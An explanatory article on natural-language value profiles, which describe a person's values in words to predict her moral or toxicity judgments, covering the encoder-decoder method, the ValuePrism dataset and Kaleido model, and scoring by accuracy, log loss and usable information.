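# Natural-language value profiles for predicting individual people's judgments

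## Describing a person's values in words and testing the description

A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that explain how one person makes a certain kind of judgment, such as whether a comment is offensive or whether an action is wrong. Usually a language model writes the description from some of the person's past answers. Researchers test the description by giving it to a model that has not seen those answers and asking it to predict the person's other answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for fitting AI systems to individual users, building systems that serve people with differing values, and studying why people disagree.

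### A worked case

The following case is invented. A woman, call her Rosa, reads five situations and marks each one acceptable, wrong, or dependent on the circumstances.

| Situation | Rosa's judgment |
|---|---|
| Telling a friend that her business plan is bad when she asked only for encouragement | Acceptable |
| Secretly reading a teenage son's messages because he has been skipping school | Wrong |
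| Reporting a neighbour who rents out a room without a licence | Depends |
| Taking home food that the office canteen would throw away, against company rules | Acceptable |
| Hiding a diagnosis from an elderly father until after his holiday | Wrong |

A language model reads the five answers and writes three lines:

- Puts honesty ahead of sparing people's feelings.
- Believes that people of any age are entitled to run their own lives and keep their affairs private.
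- Judges rule-breaking by the harm it does, not by the rule.

The sixth situation is putting a tracking app on a forgetful grandmother's phone without telling her. Rosa has already marked this wrong, but the model that wrote the three lines was not given her answer. A second model takes those lines and the new situation as input, and assigns an 80% probability that she marked it wrong, 15% that she marked it dependent on circumstances and 5% that she marked it acceptable.

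Rosa is the *rater*, the person whose judgments the models predict, and each situation is an *instance*. Her five known answers are *demonstrations*. The *encoder* is the model that turns them into three lines, called the *value profile*, and the *decoder* is the model that makes the prediction from that profile. Her answer about the tracking app is a *held-out judgment* because it wasn't used to write the profile. If the profile were tested only on the demonstrations, an encoder could do very well by writing "objects to reading teenagers' messages", which fits her second answer but doesn't help predict her other answers.

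The profile is also the only information about Rosa that passes from encoder to decoder, so the decoder can't use anything the encoder leaves out. Sorensen and colleagues describe the arrangement as an autoencoder, an established machine learning design that compresses data and then checks how much of it can be reconstructed. Here the compressed form is English text, and the check uses judgments the encoder wasn't given.

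Real profiles are longer than Rosa's and less tidy. Under the 2025 instructions, the encoder writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater *may* have, general enough to apply elsewhere. It may speculate so long as the list is exhaustive, so the resulting profile is a list of guesses. One profile from a dataset of toxicity ratings has nine entries, including "Focus on intent rather than impact", which is recognisably a value, and "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which is closer to a criticism of the rater. Rosa could also write her own profile, or someone else could write it from an interview with her. Researchers fall back on inferring a profile from ratings when they have the ratings but no access to the person.

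### Four ways to tell a model about a person

The decoder estimates the probability of each possible judgment, given the instance and some information about the rater. Sorensen and colleagues vary only that information, comparing no information, demographic facts, demonstrations and a written profile, each of which has drawbacks.

| What the decoder gets | Privacy | Length | Readability | Risk of stereotyping |
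|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rosa discloses nothing | None | Nothing to read | High if everyone gets the same single answer, lower if the model gives the spread of answers |
| Demographics | Discloses facts such as income, religion or party | A short list | Easy, but gives no reason for any answer | High if everyone in a group gets the group's answer |
| Demonstrations | Discloses her actual answers | Grows with each example | Easy one by one, but the reader must find the pattern | Low |
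| Value profile | Discloses beliefs she may never have stated | A few lines | Easy to read and to correct | Lower than with groups, but one bad guess affects many predictions |

Demographic information can be harmful even when it is short. The datasets in the 2025 paper that include demographics record between 5 and 20 items per rater, and one hate-speech dataset among them records whether the rater identifies as transgender and has been a target of toxic comments. There is also a moral objection to using demographics. People don't choose the country they are born in but have at least some say over their values, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse. This argument doesn't cover a profile that an encoder guessed and nobody showed to Rosa, because she hasn't endorsed it. The same paper still recommends collecting demographics to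 check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

In the 2025 experiments, people's past answers, called demonstrations, generally carried the most predictive information, followed by profiles and then demographics. But a list of thirty old ratings does not show Rosa what the system has concluded about her, and she can correct the conclusion only by changing the ratings. Demonstrations may also help a decoder for reasons unrelated to values, since free-text answers reveal raters' habits of phrasing along with their opinions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that every rating also depends on the options offered, because nobody can choose a view that was not among them.

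Value profiles pose a privacy risk of their own. Rosa agreed to judge five situations, but not to have a machine write down what her judgments imply about her. She might not want an employer or a relative to read the profile, even if every line were true.

### Why model individuals at all

Most systems that learn from human ratings do not represent individual raters like Rosa. If five people rate a comment and three call it offensive, the system usually stores "offensive" and treats the other two ratings as noise. That is reasonable when the two dissenters have missed something, as can happen when people count the dogs in a photograph. It is much less reasonable when people judge hate speech or choose the better of two chatbot replies, because both sides may have understood the question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback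 in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. This common technique trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers, but it fits the model to an average preference and discards the variation around it.

Sorting raters into groups recovers some of that variation, but giving each group a single answer still hides the differences within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of what averages can hide. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts the overall 50:50 split without error. The example extends to individuals, since a model could correctly predict that 80% of a group say yes and be badly wrong about which members do.

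Another option is to predict the distribution of answers for the population or for each group. This accounts for disagreement, but it requires many people to rate the same instance and doesn't show who disagrees with whom or why. Modelling individuals avoids both problems, because each rater gives one answer per instance and no two raters need to have seen the same instances. Researchers can then combine the individual predictions into a distribution for a group or population, whereas they can't recover one person's answers from a population's percentages.

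Predicting individuals also has drawbacks. Treating Rosa's answer as the one correct target assumes that she would give it again next week, but people are not always that consistent. A single person also supplies little data, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer distinctions need stronger evidence, since a model can invent differences between people who agree. They add that predicting individuals accurately is different from representing a population. A system could be right about every rater in a study and still be useless for people unlike them.

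### Where the idea came from

Researchers working on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, encountered the readability problem early. These systems typically store each user as a long list of numbers that the user could not interpret. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan built a film recommender that instead describes its user in sentences, in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (2019).

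Their method starts from tags that viewers attach to films, such as "action" or "twist ending". For each tag, the system averages the user's ratings of films that carry it, on a scale from −1 for dislike to +1 for like. The tag's weight is the distance of this average from zero, the neutral point. The system treats pairs of tags in much the same way to find exceptions. It discards tags that apply to too few of the user's films or whose average could easily be due to chance. It then picks statements one at a time, favouring strong preferences that cover films the earlier statements don't, and uses templates to turn them into sentences. In one example, the system tells a user that she dislikes adventure films unless they are also thrillers, and names *Twister*.

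The paper distinguishes transparency, an honest account of how the system chooses, from justification, a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it chooses. The same distinction applies to value profiles. Balog and colleagues tested a fully transparent version, whose model of the user contained only the statements selected for display, and a partly transparent one that used many more statements than it displayed. In a study with 122 people, they scored the first five recommendations on a measure that reaches 1 when the films a person likes best come first. The fully transparent version scored 0.54, the partly transparent one 0.66, and a strong conventional method 0.62. Adding information about each film's general popularity raised the two versions to 0.75 and 0.78, but a list of the most popular films, identical for everybody, scored 0.72. Much of the apparent success therefore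 came from information about what people in general like, so a test of value profiles needs a comparison with a decoder given no information about the rater.

Templates can express only what the tags contain. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes free text that must be *scrutable*, meaning short and clear enough for a person to review and edit directly. It splits the work into writing a summary from past behaviour and recommending from that summary alone. These two steps correspond to the encoder and decoder. A longer summary can hold more about the person but is more tiring to check.

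An illustration in the paper shows why it helps to have people check their own summaries. A viewer dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*, and is summarised as disliking romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. This is a fair guess from his ratings, but it is wrong. He corrects the summary to say that he likes refined romantic comedies but dislikes drunken behaviour, and that he dislikes violence unless the cinematography is very good.

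Language models have since made such summaries easy to produce. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) replaced the lists of numbers with profiles that a language model wrote from users' reviews. It reported that the vast majority of these profiles contained only likes, because the average rating was 4 out of 5. *SteerEval* (2026) reviews the work so far and finds that systems using such profiles are usually as accurate as existing ones and sometimes more accurate, while the main intended benefit remains that users can see and change the system's description of them.

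Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, supplied the other half of the idea. In constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, developers train a model to follow written principles, but there is a single set of principles for everyone. Other researchers built Kaleido, a model that generates the values bearing on a situation, whoever is judging it. The 2024 roadmap then described what it would mean for one model to serve many sets of values. Among its three kinds of pluralism (the other two are presenting all reasonable answers and matching how often a population gives each answer) is *steerable pluralism*, which Sorensen and colleagues define in steps:

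- Let *A* be a set of attributes that a model should be able to reflect, such as particular values, schools of thought or groups with a shared culture.
- A response *y* to a query *x* faithfully reflects an attribute *a* in *A* if *y* is consistent with *a* or follows from it.
- A model *M* is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, given *x* and *a*, it produces a response *M*(*x*, *a*) that faithfully reflects *a*.

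A value profile can serve as the attribute *a*. The roadmap notes that somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and that broad attributes hide differences among the people they describe. Writing *a* for one person reduces the second problem. But the definition still requires faithfulness only to the attribute, not to the person, so a decoder could follow Rosa's profile perfectly even if the profile was wrong about her.

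### Predicting a person and describing her truly

We therefore need to ask separately whether the profile predicts the person's judgments and whether it accurately describes what she values.

Suppose the encoder had replaced Rosa's second line with "Objects to going behind the backs of people one is close to." The new line explains her answers about the messages and the diagnosis just as well. It also predicts that she will condemn the secret tracking app, so the two profiles do equally well on the held-out judgment. But they describe different people, one who minds the intrusion and one who minds the secrecy. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can support the same ratings and that the encoder may pick among them arbitrarily.

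The two profiles would predict different judgments in some cases. For example, a daughter might openly tell her father that she will manage his money from now on, against his wishes. Rosa should call this wrong if she cares about people running their own lives, but she has no reason to object if she cares only about secrecy. A test made up entirely of secret intrusions would not reveal this difference, however many it contained. Correct predictions are evidence for one description over another only in cases where the two lead to different answers.

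Wu and Bodhwani say that predictive fit is necessary, but not enough, to justify reading social meaning into an inferred representation, and that the same is true of natural-language profiles. They ask whether the description stays stable when inferred again from a different sample, whether it works on new questions, whether it adds anything to a few prior answers, and whether people confirm the interpretation.

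Accurate prediction does seem insufficient to show that a profile is good. Whether it is necessary is more doubtful if the profile describes a person's values, because a true profile could still predict badly. What people say they prefer can differ from what they choose, as Radlinski and colleagues note, so a summary can match a person's stated interests and still fail to predict her choices. Rosa, for example, may sincerely believe in privacy but make an exception whenever she is frightened for someone. The decoder's predictions may also be based on a different meaning of "honesty" from hers.

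Rosa's existing judgments may also not be the right standard for testing her profile. Sorensen and colleagues compare editing a profile to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Rosa might read that she puts honesty ahead of people's feelings, decide that this is not how she wants to treat a frightened father, and change both that line and her mind about the diagnosis. The edited profile would then describe her values better, even though it would predict her old answers less well.

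## ValuePrism and Kaleido: values, rights and duties generated for a situation

The encoder in Rosa's case infers her values from her answers. Two years before value profiles were introduced, a related project started from a situation instead and listed the values that anyone might apply to it. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ValuePrism, a dataset of these lists, and Kaleido, a language model trained on it.

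The dataset doesn't include individual raters, but its lists of values, rights and duties still matter for predicting their judgments. A judgment like Rosa's depends on which considerations she sees in a case and how much weight she gives each one. Kaleido addresses only the considerations. If it identifies them well, a model of Rosa needs to supply only her weights.

### Values, rights and duties

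Sorensen and colleagues sort considerations into three types:

- **Values** are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish for their own sake, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- **Rights** are entitlements or claims that a person has against others or against society. Some are positive, like the right to education, and some are negative, like the right not to be harmed.
- **Duties** are obligations that a person owes to others or to society. They give her a reason to act whether or not she wants to, and breaking one may justify blame.

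Values, rights and duties overlap a good deal. A single lie can violate the value of honesty, the duty to tell the truth and someone's right to truthful information. This overlap causes trouble when a system adds considerations together.

The project draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many values and that they do not all reduce to one. This differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. The researchers do not firmly commit to either view. They worry that majority verdicts also hide the conflicts between values, such as honesty and friendship, that make a case difficult.

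### Making ValuePrism

The situations come from 1.3 million queries that users typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. The researchers used a language model, Flan-T5, to remove entries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and used keywords to remove questions. Sexual and toxic content made up a disproportionate share of what remained, so they drew 95% of the final set of about 31,000 situations from the milder material.

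People typed these situations into a system that makes moral judgments, so they are not a sample of the decisions people face. When the researchers grouped similar situations, the largest group contained 732 variations on stealing bread to relieve hunger, and the next largest, on giving to charity, contained 81.

For each situation, the researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to list every value, right and duty people might think relevant, including conflicting ones. GPT-4 also wrote a rationale of one to three sentences for each item and stated its *valence*, meaning whether the item supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. For "robbing for eating", it listed survival, well-being, the right to food and the duty to survive as supporting the action. It listed security, justice, the right to property and the duties to respect property and uphold the law as opposing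 it.

The result was 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation, at a cost of $1,043.80. Values account for 97,700 of them, duties for 71,600 and rights for 49,000. The researchers thought their own lists were more precise than GPT-4's but that GPT-4 often had the better breadth, and paying people to write a dataset of this size would have cost too much. So ValuePrism records what GPT-4 thought people might care about in the middle of 2023. (A set of 50 medical cases introduced in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is also called VALUEPRISM but has no connection with it. That instrument infers priorities from choices between two treatments.)

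### Training Kaleido

Kaleido learned four tasks from these entries. The examples below all concern telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings.

| Task | What the model gets | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The situation | A consideration, such as honesty |
| Relevance | The situation and a consideration | Yes for honesty, no for economic well-being |
| Valence | The situation and a consideration | Opposes for honesty, supports for the friend's well-being |
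| Explanation | The situation and a consideration | A sentence connecting the two |

For relevance and valence, the model gives a probability for each possible answer, whereas GPT-4 had supplied only the labels. For example, the model can give a 90% probability that honesty opposes the lie and a 10% probability that it could go either way.

The relevance task needs examples of irrelevant considerations, which GPT-4 had not written, so the researchers made them by pairing each situation with an item from a different one. For example, they paired punctuality with cooking a dinner that nobody else likes. In Kaleido, a *relevant* item is therefore roughly one that GPT-4 would have listed for the situation. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from what a person would find relevant.

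Kaleido is a Flan-T5 model trained on all four tasks at once, in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard version has 3 billion parameters and took 19 hours to train on two graphics processors. On situations kept out of training, it matched the relevance labels 88% of the time (guessing would score 50%) and GPT-4's valence labels 81% of the time.

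To produce a full list for a new situation, a program has Kaleido generate 100 candidates and score the relevance of each. The program goes through them from most to least relevant and adds each one to the list unless it scores below a threshold or closely resembles an item of the same type already there. It judges resemblance by shared words and by a second model that compares meanings. Changing the thresholds makes the list longer or shorter.

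The lists change with the details of the situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the action. If Marco does not agree, consent opposes it, and if he is sick, health becomes relevant and opposes it too.

### Whether people accept the lists

Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, checked a tenth of ValuePrism, with three workers on each situation. All three called an item good in 91% of cases and its valence correct in 87%. "Good" meant relevant, sensible and reasonable, and the instructions told workers who disagreed with an item to ask whether someone else could find it reasonable. This suits a dataset meant to contain opposing views. But a worker who thinks stealing food is always wrong should still approve "right to food", so the 91% doesn't measure how many items the workers agreed with.

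The workers also agreed little about which items were bad. Each approved 97% of items on average, and all three approved the same item about 91% of the time, which is what would be expected if each had approved 97% at random. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement score that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence. Sorensen and colleagues correctly reply that kappa is known to be low when nearly every answer is the same, but the workers' check still offers little help in finding the errors.

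Workers could also report a missing value, right or duty, and did so 0.35% of the time. They had to write down what was missing, which gave workers in a hurry a reason not to report it.

In a second study, the researchers recruited 613 people in the United States through CloudResearch, a service that can target demographic groups, and showed them 683 considerations across 100 situations. Participants were asked whether they themselves agreed with each claim and whether the list left out their own perspective. They agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. Many of those reports said only "Yes", or something like "do what is correct" that does not fit the three types. Even so, 30% is far higher than 0.35%, and it is more relevant to whether Rosa's reasons would be on the list.

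Some of their rejections are easy to understand. Only 8% agreed that a tenant might have a duty of gratitude to tip the landlord, and 24% agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families are pursuing justice.

The researchers looked for differences across eight demographic categories, including religion, race and politics, and found none that were significant after correcting for 32 tests. This is weak evidence that the dataset represents everyone equally, because the sample included only three Hindus and two Muslims, and nobody from outside the United States. The researchers also compared each group's average over all the claims, which can hide disagreements about particular ones. Liberals agreed with 83% of claims and conservatives with 80%, but when the action was giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives and only 4 of 16 liberals accepted an appeal to personal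 responsibility. The researchers chose this example for its large gap, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

This study came close to testing a model of individuals, because it recorded which considerations each person accepted. But it did not ask people for their verdict on the action, so nobody can check whether those considerations would have predicted it.

### Kaleido against GPT-4

The researchers then compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. Two workers per situation saw the lists side by side, without valences or explanations, and chose the better one. GPT-4's lists averaged 7.0 items. The figures below are Kaleido's win rates in per cent, where 50 means it was level with GPT-4.

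| Version | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 billion | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion, longer lists | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 billion, shorter lists | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 billion, no relevance filter | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 11.2 |
| 3 billion, writing the whole list at once | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 6.8 |

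Small models rarely beat the model that wrote their training data. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that Kaleido benefits from specialising and from using its relevance score as a critic. Filtering by that score does seem to help, since the longer lists did better with the filter than without it at almost the same length. Length matters too, because the same 3-billion-parameter model goes from clearly losing to clearly winning when it lists eleven items instead of five. Some of the 58.3% therefore probably comes from Kaleido's lists being longer than GPT-4's. The two workers also agreed on the overall preference only 57% of the time.

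Workers accepted valence labels and explanations from the 11-billion-parameter model about as often as those from GPT-4. They accepted 92.6% of the 11-billion-parameter model's valence labels and 93.1% of GPT-4's, and just under 95% of the explanations from each.

Kaleido predicted relevance much less well. The researchers collected 18 judgments on each of about 700 considerations and compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five models, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Even at 0.31, the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that share. But GPT-4 had listed all of these items for their situations, so few were plainly irrelevant, which tends to lower a correlation.

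Larger models did no better, which is harder to explain away. The smallest matched 66% of the relevance labels in ValuePrism and the largest 89%, yet their correlations with people's judgments were 0.28 and 0.25. Predicting GPT-4's lists more accurately did not bring the model closer to human judgments of relevance. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest model is overconfident.

### False balance and human rights

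A system built to find opposing values might produce them even when only one side is reasonable. To test for this false balance, the researchers wrote ten actions that they thought no reasonable person could support, including genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten that they thought no reasonable person could oppose, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido produced no support for the first ten and no objections to the second ten. The researchers call this limited evidence, which is fair because the test covered only twenty extreme cases.

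Kaleido can fail in other ways on ordinary cases. One of the ten outputs that the researchers printed as random examples is about showing a picture to a blind child. Kaleido lists education, creativity and the right to access information through visual aids in favour, and lists nothing against it. Another output lists loyalty as a reason against gambling with one's boss, even though its explanation says that such gambling may show loyalty.

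The researchers also checked whether ValuePrism covers the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights, searched the dataset for the 20 closest entries to each, and decided by hand whether any of them matched. They found a match for 97.5% of the rights, though some matches are loose. For example, they matched the right to an international order in which everyone's rights can be realised with "the right to freedom". The one right without a match protects privacy, the home and a person's reputation. The search may have missed a match, since GPT-4's list for declaring one's full income to the tax office includes a right to privacy.

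### From a list to a verdict

Kaleido's main purpose is to list considerations, but the same scores can produce a judgment. For an action *a*, the rule is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v*|*a*) × *V*(*v*|*a*)

where the sum runs over every consideration *v* on the list, *R*(*v*|*a*) is its relevance to the action and *V*(*v*|*a*) is its valence. A highly relevant consideration therefore pulls harder on the verdict than a marginal one.

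Take telling a lie to spare a friend's feelings, with invented numbers:

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Either | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (value) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Friend's well-being (value) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Truthful information (right) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Caring for friends (duty) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Sum after multiplying by relevance** | | **1.06** | **0.47** | **1.27** |

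Honesty adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the case against the lie, and the friend's well-being adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the case for it. Dividing the three sums by their total of 2.80 gives 38% for supports, 17% for either and 45% for opposes, a narrow result against the lie.

Sorensen and colleagues point out that a user can set the weight of any value to zero. For somebody who does not care about honesty, removing that row leaves sums of 1.06, 0.38 and 0.46, which makes 56% for supports, 20% for either and 24% for opposes. This changes the verdict, and a reader can trace the change to the honesty row.

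One extension is to give each person a weight *w*(*v*) for every consideration and multiply it into the rule. Rosa puts honesty ahead of people's feelings, so her weight for honesty might be 2, which would raise opposition to the lie to 56%. These weights would be similar to a value profile but in numerical form, and researchers could test them on held-out judgments in the same way.

The human studies in the 2023 paper check whether people accept the listed considerations as reasonable, relevant or correctly labelled. They do not estimate any individual's weights, so they cannot test whether a person's weights predict her judgments.

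The weights would be hard to estimate. With eight considerations per situation, Rosa's five answers could involve up to forty weights, and many combinations would fit all five equally well. Considerations from other situations would have no weight unless the system treated, for example, "truthfulness" as similar to "honesty". A written profile has an advantage here, because a decoder can apply "puts honesty first" to a consideration that was absent from Rosa's five situations.

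Overlap between types is also a problem. The program removes repeats only within a type, so the value of honesty and the right to truthful information both stay on the list and count against the lie. Somebody who gives honesty no weight presumably cares little about the right to truthful information either, but it still counts unless she removes it too. In one of Kaleido's published outputs, for "driving at the maximum speed of the road", rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws are all listed as opposing the action. Driving at the speed limit is legal, so the list repeats the same mistake three times.

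Adding is only one way to combine values. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared adding with multiplying as ways to settle a compromise between groups. In one example, three proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One saves the groups $51, $1 and $1, another saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the last saves each group $51. Adding the savings favours the second proposal, with a total of $203. Multiplying them favours the last, because one small number greatly reduces a product. Where the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the result of multiplying. The study was about benefits to separate groups, not one person's values, so it does not show that Rosa multiplies. It does make the simple sum in Kaleido's rule an assumption that needs testing. The sum also gives a value the same weight whatever else is at stake,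 which would not suit the Rosa who believes in privacy except when she is frightened for someone.

### How well the verdicts match people's

Sorensen and colleagues tested the rule on four collections of moral judgments, without training it on any of them. They compared it with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer, and with Delphi, which had been trained on judgments of this kind. They also tried a light correction, using logistic regression to adjust Kaleido's outputs to the answers in each collection. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

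| Collection | Majority class | Kaleido's rule | With correction | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (online speech) | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

On ETHICS and Moral Stories, the rule is about 25 points above the baseline, a good result for a model that was not trained on these judgments. On the other two datasets it barely beats giving the same answer every time, and Delphi is well ahead on all four. The correction adds almost 15 points on Social Chemistry, so Kaleido's outputs there were informative but on the wrong scale.

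That correction suggests a way to fit Kaleido to one person, by adjusting its outputs to that person's answers instead of to a whole collection. But all four tests have one right answer per item and don't record who gave it, so a rule could score 100% on them without predicting how one person's judgments differ from another's.

The paper comes closest to studying disagreement between people in its test of *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. With three possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when one is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. The invented verdict on the lie has an entropy of 1.48, close to the maximum, while a verdict of 95%, 3% and 2% would have about 0.33. If Kaleido's considerations support different verdicts, people who rank them differently should disagree, so high entropy should go with disagreement.

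The researchers tested this on MoralChoice, which contains 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, and on Social Chemistry. Higher entropy went with ambiguity in MoralChoice and with controversy in Social Chemistry, though nobody had trained the model to predict either. The measure of controversy is indirect, however. Social Chemistry records crowdworkers' guesses about how many people would agree with a judgment, and the researchers compared only judgments rated at 99% or more with those rated below 50%. The result supports the idea that some moral disagreement comes from conflicting values. The system would still need the weight Rosa gives each value to predict which side she will take.

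### Later uses

Later studies have reused ValuePrism as test data. In their 2025 value-profile experiments, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value as if it were a rater. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, treat the GPT-4 entries as annotations and group them by theme, such as care or obedience to the law. They then train a model to predict the valence and keep its probabilities accurate within each group. At test time, their method chooses the group from the rationale attached to the entry it is predicting. That works for ValuePrism because GPT-4 wrote a rationale for every entry, but somebody predicting Rosa's next judgment would not yet have her reasons for it.

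*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes Kaleido in a direct test of steering. The task is to choose the reply that best fits a target, which sets a level from 0 to 1 for each attribute. One benchmark has 336 moral questions with replies scored on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The other has 500 prompts with two replies each, scored on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The correct reply is the one whose scores, based on human annotation, are closest to the target.

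In their own method, few-shot comparative regression, a language model scores all the replies together on one attribute, given five similar examples with known scores. The system repeats this for each attribute, then picks the reply whose scores are nearest the target. For Kaleido, they turned valence into a score by counting "supports" as 1, "either" as 0.5 and "opposes" as 0. If Kaleido gives those answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for care, the reply scores 0.8 on care.

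Kaleido did only slightly better than choosing at random, and about as well as describing the target to a language model in the prompt. Few-shot comparative regression did best, but its lead was small with small models, where it averaged between 55% and 56% across all targets. Guessing on the second benchmark gives 50%. With a 70-billion-parameter model and repeated sampling, it reached 59% on the moral questions and 68% on the other benchmark, over a smaller set of targets. Kaleido followed targets asking for low scores about as well as those asking for high ones, whereas describing the target in a prompt did poorly on the low ones because language models tend to give replies that sound moral and helpful.

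The comparison puts Kaleido at some disadvantage. It omits the relevance score and uses a question and a reply as input, whereas Kaleido was trained on short descriptions of actions. The second benchmark also asks about verbosity, which is not really a moral value. Still, Kaleido also gained little on the moral questions, which are close to what it was built for. Adams and colleagues built the targets in both benchmarks from combinations of numbers they set themselves, and counted every attribute in a target equally. They leave unequal weights and studies with real users to future work.

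## What a test on unseen judgments measures

A test of Rosa's profile measures how well the profile predicts her own held-out judgments, unlike the tests of Kaleido. The choice of scoring method can change which description looks better.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of judgments for which the model's most likely answer matches the person's. When answers lie on a scale, researchers often give partial credit for close predictions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides the size of each error by the scale's range and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

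Unlike accuracy, *log loss* takes account of the model's confidence. It is the average, over all judgments, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. The loss on a single judgment is 0.22 if the model gave that answer a probability of 80%, 1.61 if it gave 20%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. These values are in nats, but log loss can also be reported in bits by using logarithms to base 2.

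Suppose two predictors each forecast 100 of Rosa's judgments, which can only be "wrong" or "acceptable". Both give her actual judgment the higher probability in 80 cases, but they assign different probabilities. The table includes a coin toss for comparison.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its favoured answer 80% every time | 80% | 0.50 |
| Gives its favoured answer 99% every time | 80% | 0.93 |
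| Gives both answers 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The 99% predictor has a worse log loss than the coin toss because each of its 20 mistakes adds 4.61. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) reports a similar pattern in language models that were trained for too long. By the tenth pass through the training data, log loss on unseen examples had worsened, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had given correct labels lower probabilities long before they switched to predicting wrong ones.

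The 80% predictor is also *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Calibrated predictors can still differ in quality. Suppose a second predictor assigns 95% to its answers in 60 cases and gets 57 right, then assigns 57.5% in the other 40 and gets 23 right. It is also calibrated and right 80 times, but its log loss is lower, at 0.39, because it separates easy cases from hard ones. Calibration also doesn't require knowledge of Rosa. If 70% of people object to secret tracking, a model that gives everybody a 70% chance of objecting is perfectly calibrated on that question.

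### Usable information

A model can lower its log loss by using information about the situation as well as information about the person. Most people object to cruelty, so a model can predict Rosa's view of it without any information about her. To measure what her profile adds, we have to subtract the model's log loss with the profile from its log loss without it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for this, called *predictive V-information* or usable information. Sorensen and colleagues use a version with three variables. *A* is the information about the rater, *B* is her judgment and *C* is the instance. V is the *predictive family*, the set of prediction rules available, such as all the rules that a particular language model could learn. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average log loss that any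 rule *f* in V can reach:

*H*(*B* | *A*, *C*) = inf E[−log *f*[*a*, *c*](*b*)]

Here *f*[*a*, *c*](*b*) is the probability that the rule gives to judgment *b* after reading *a* and *c*, E is the average over cases, and inf picks out the lowest value across the family. Replacing *A* with a blank gives *H*(*B* | nothing, *C*), the lowest loss for a model that reads only the instance. Usable information is the difference:

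*I*(*A* → *B* | *C*) = *H*(*B* | nothing, *C*) − *H*(*B* | *A*, *C*)

Xu and colleagues require every family to include rules that ignore *A*, so extra information can't raise the lowest achievable loss, and usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

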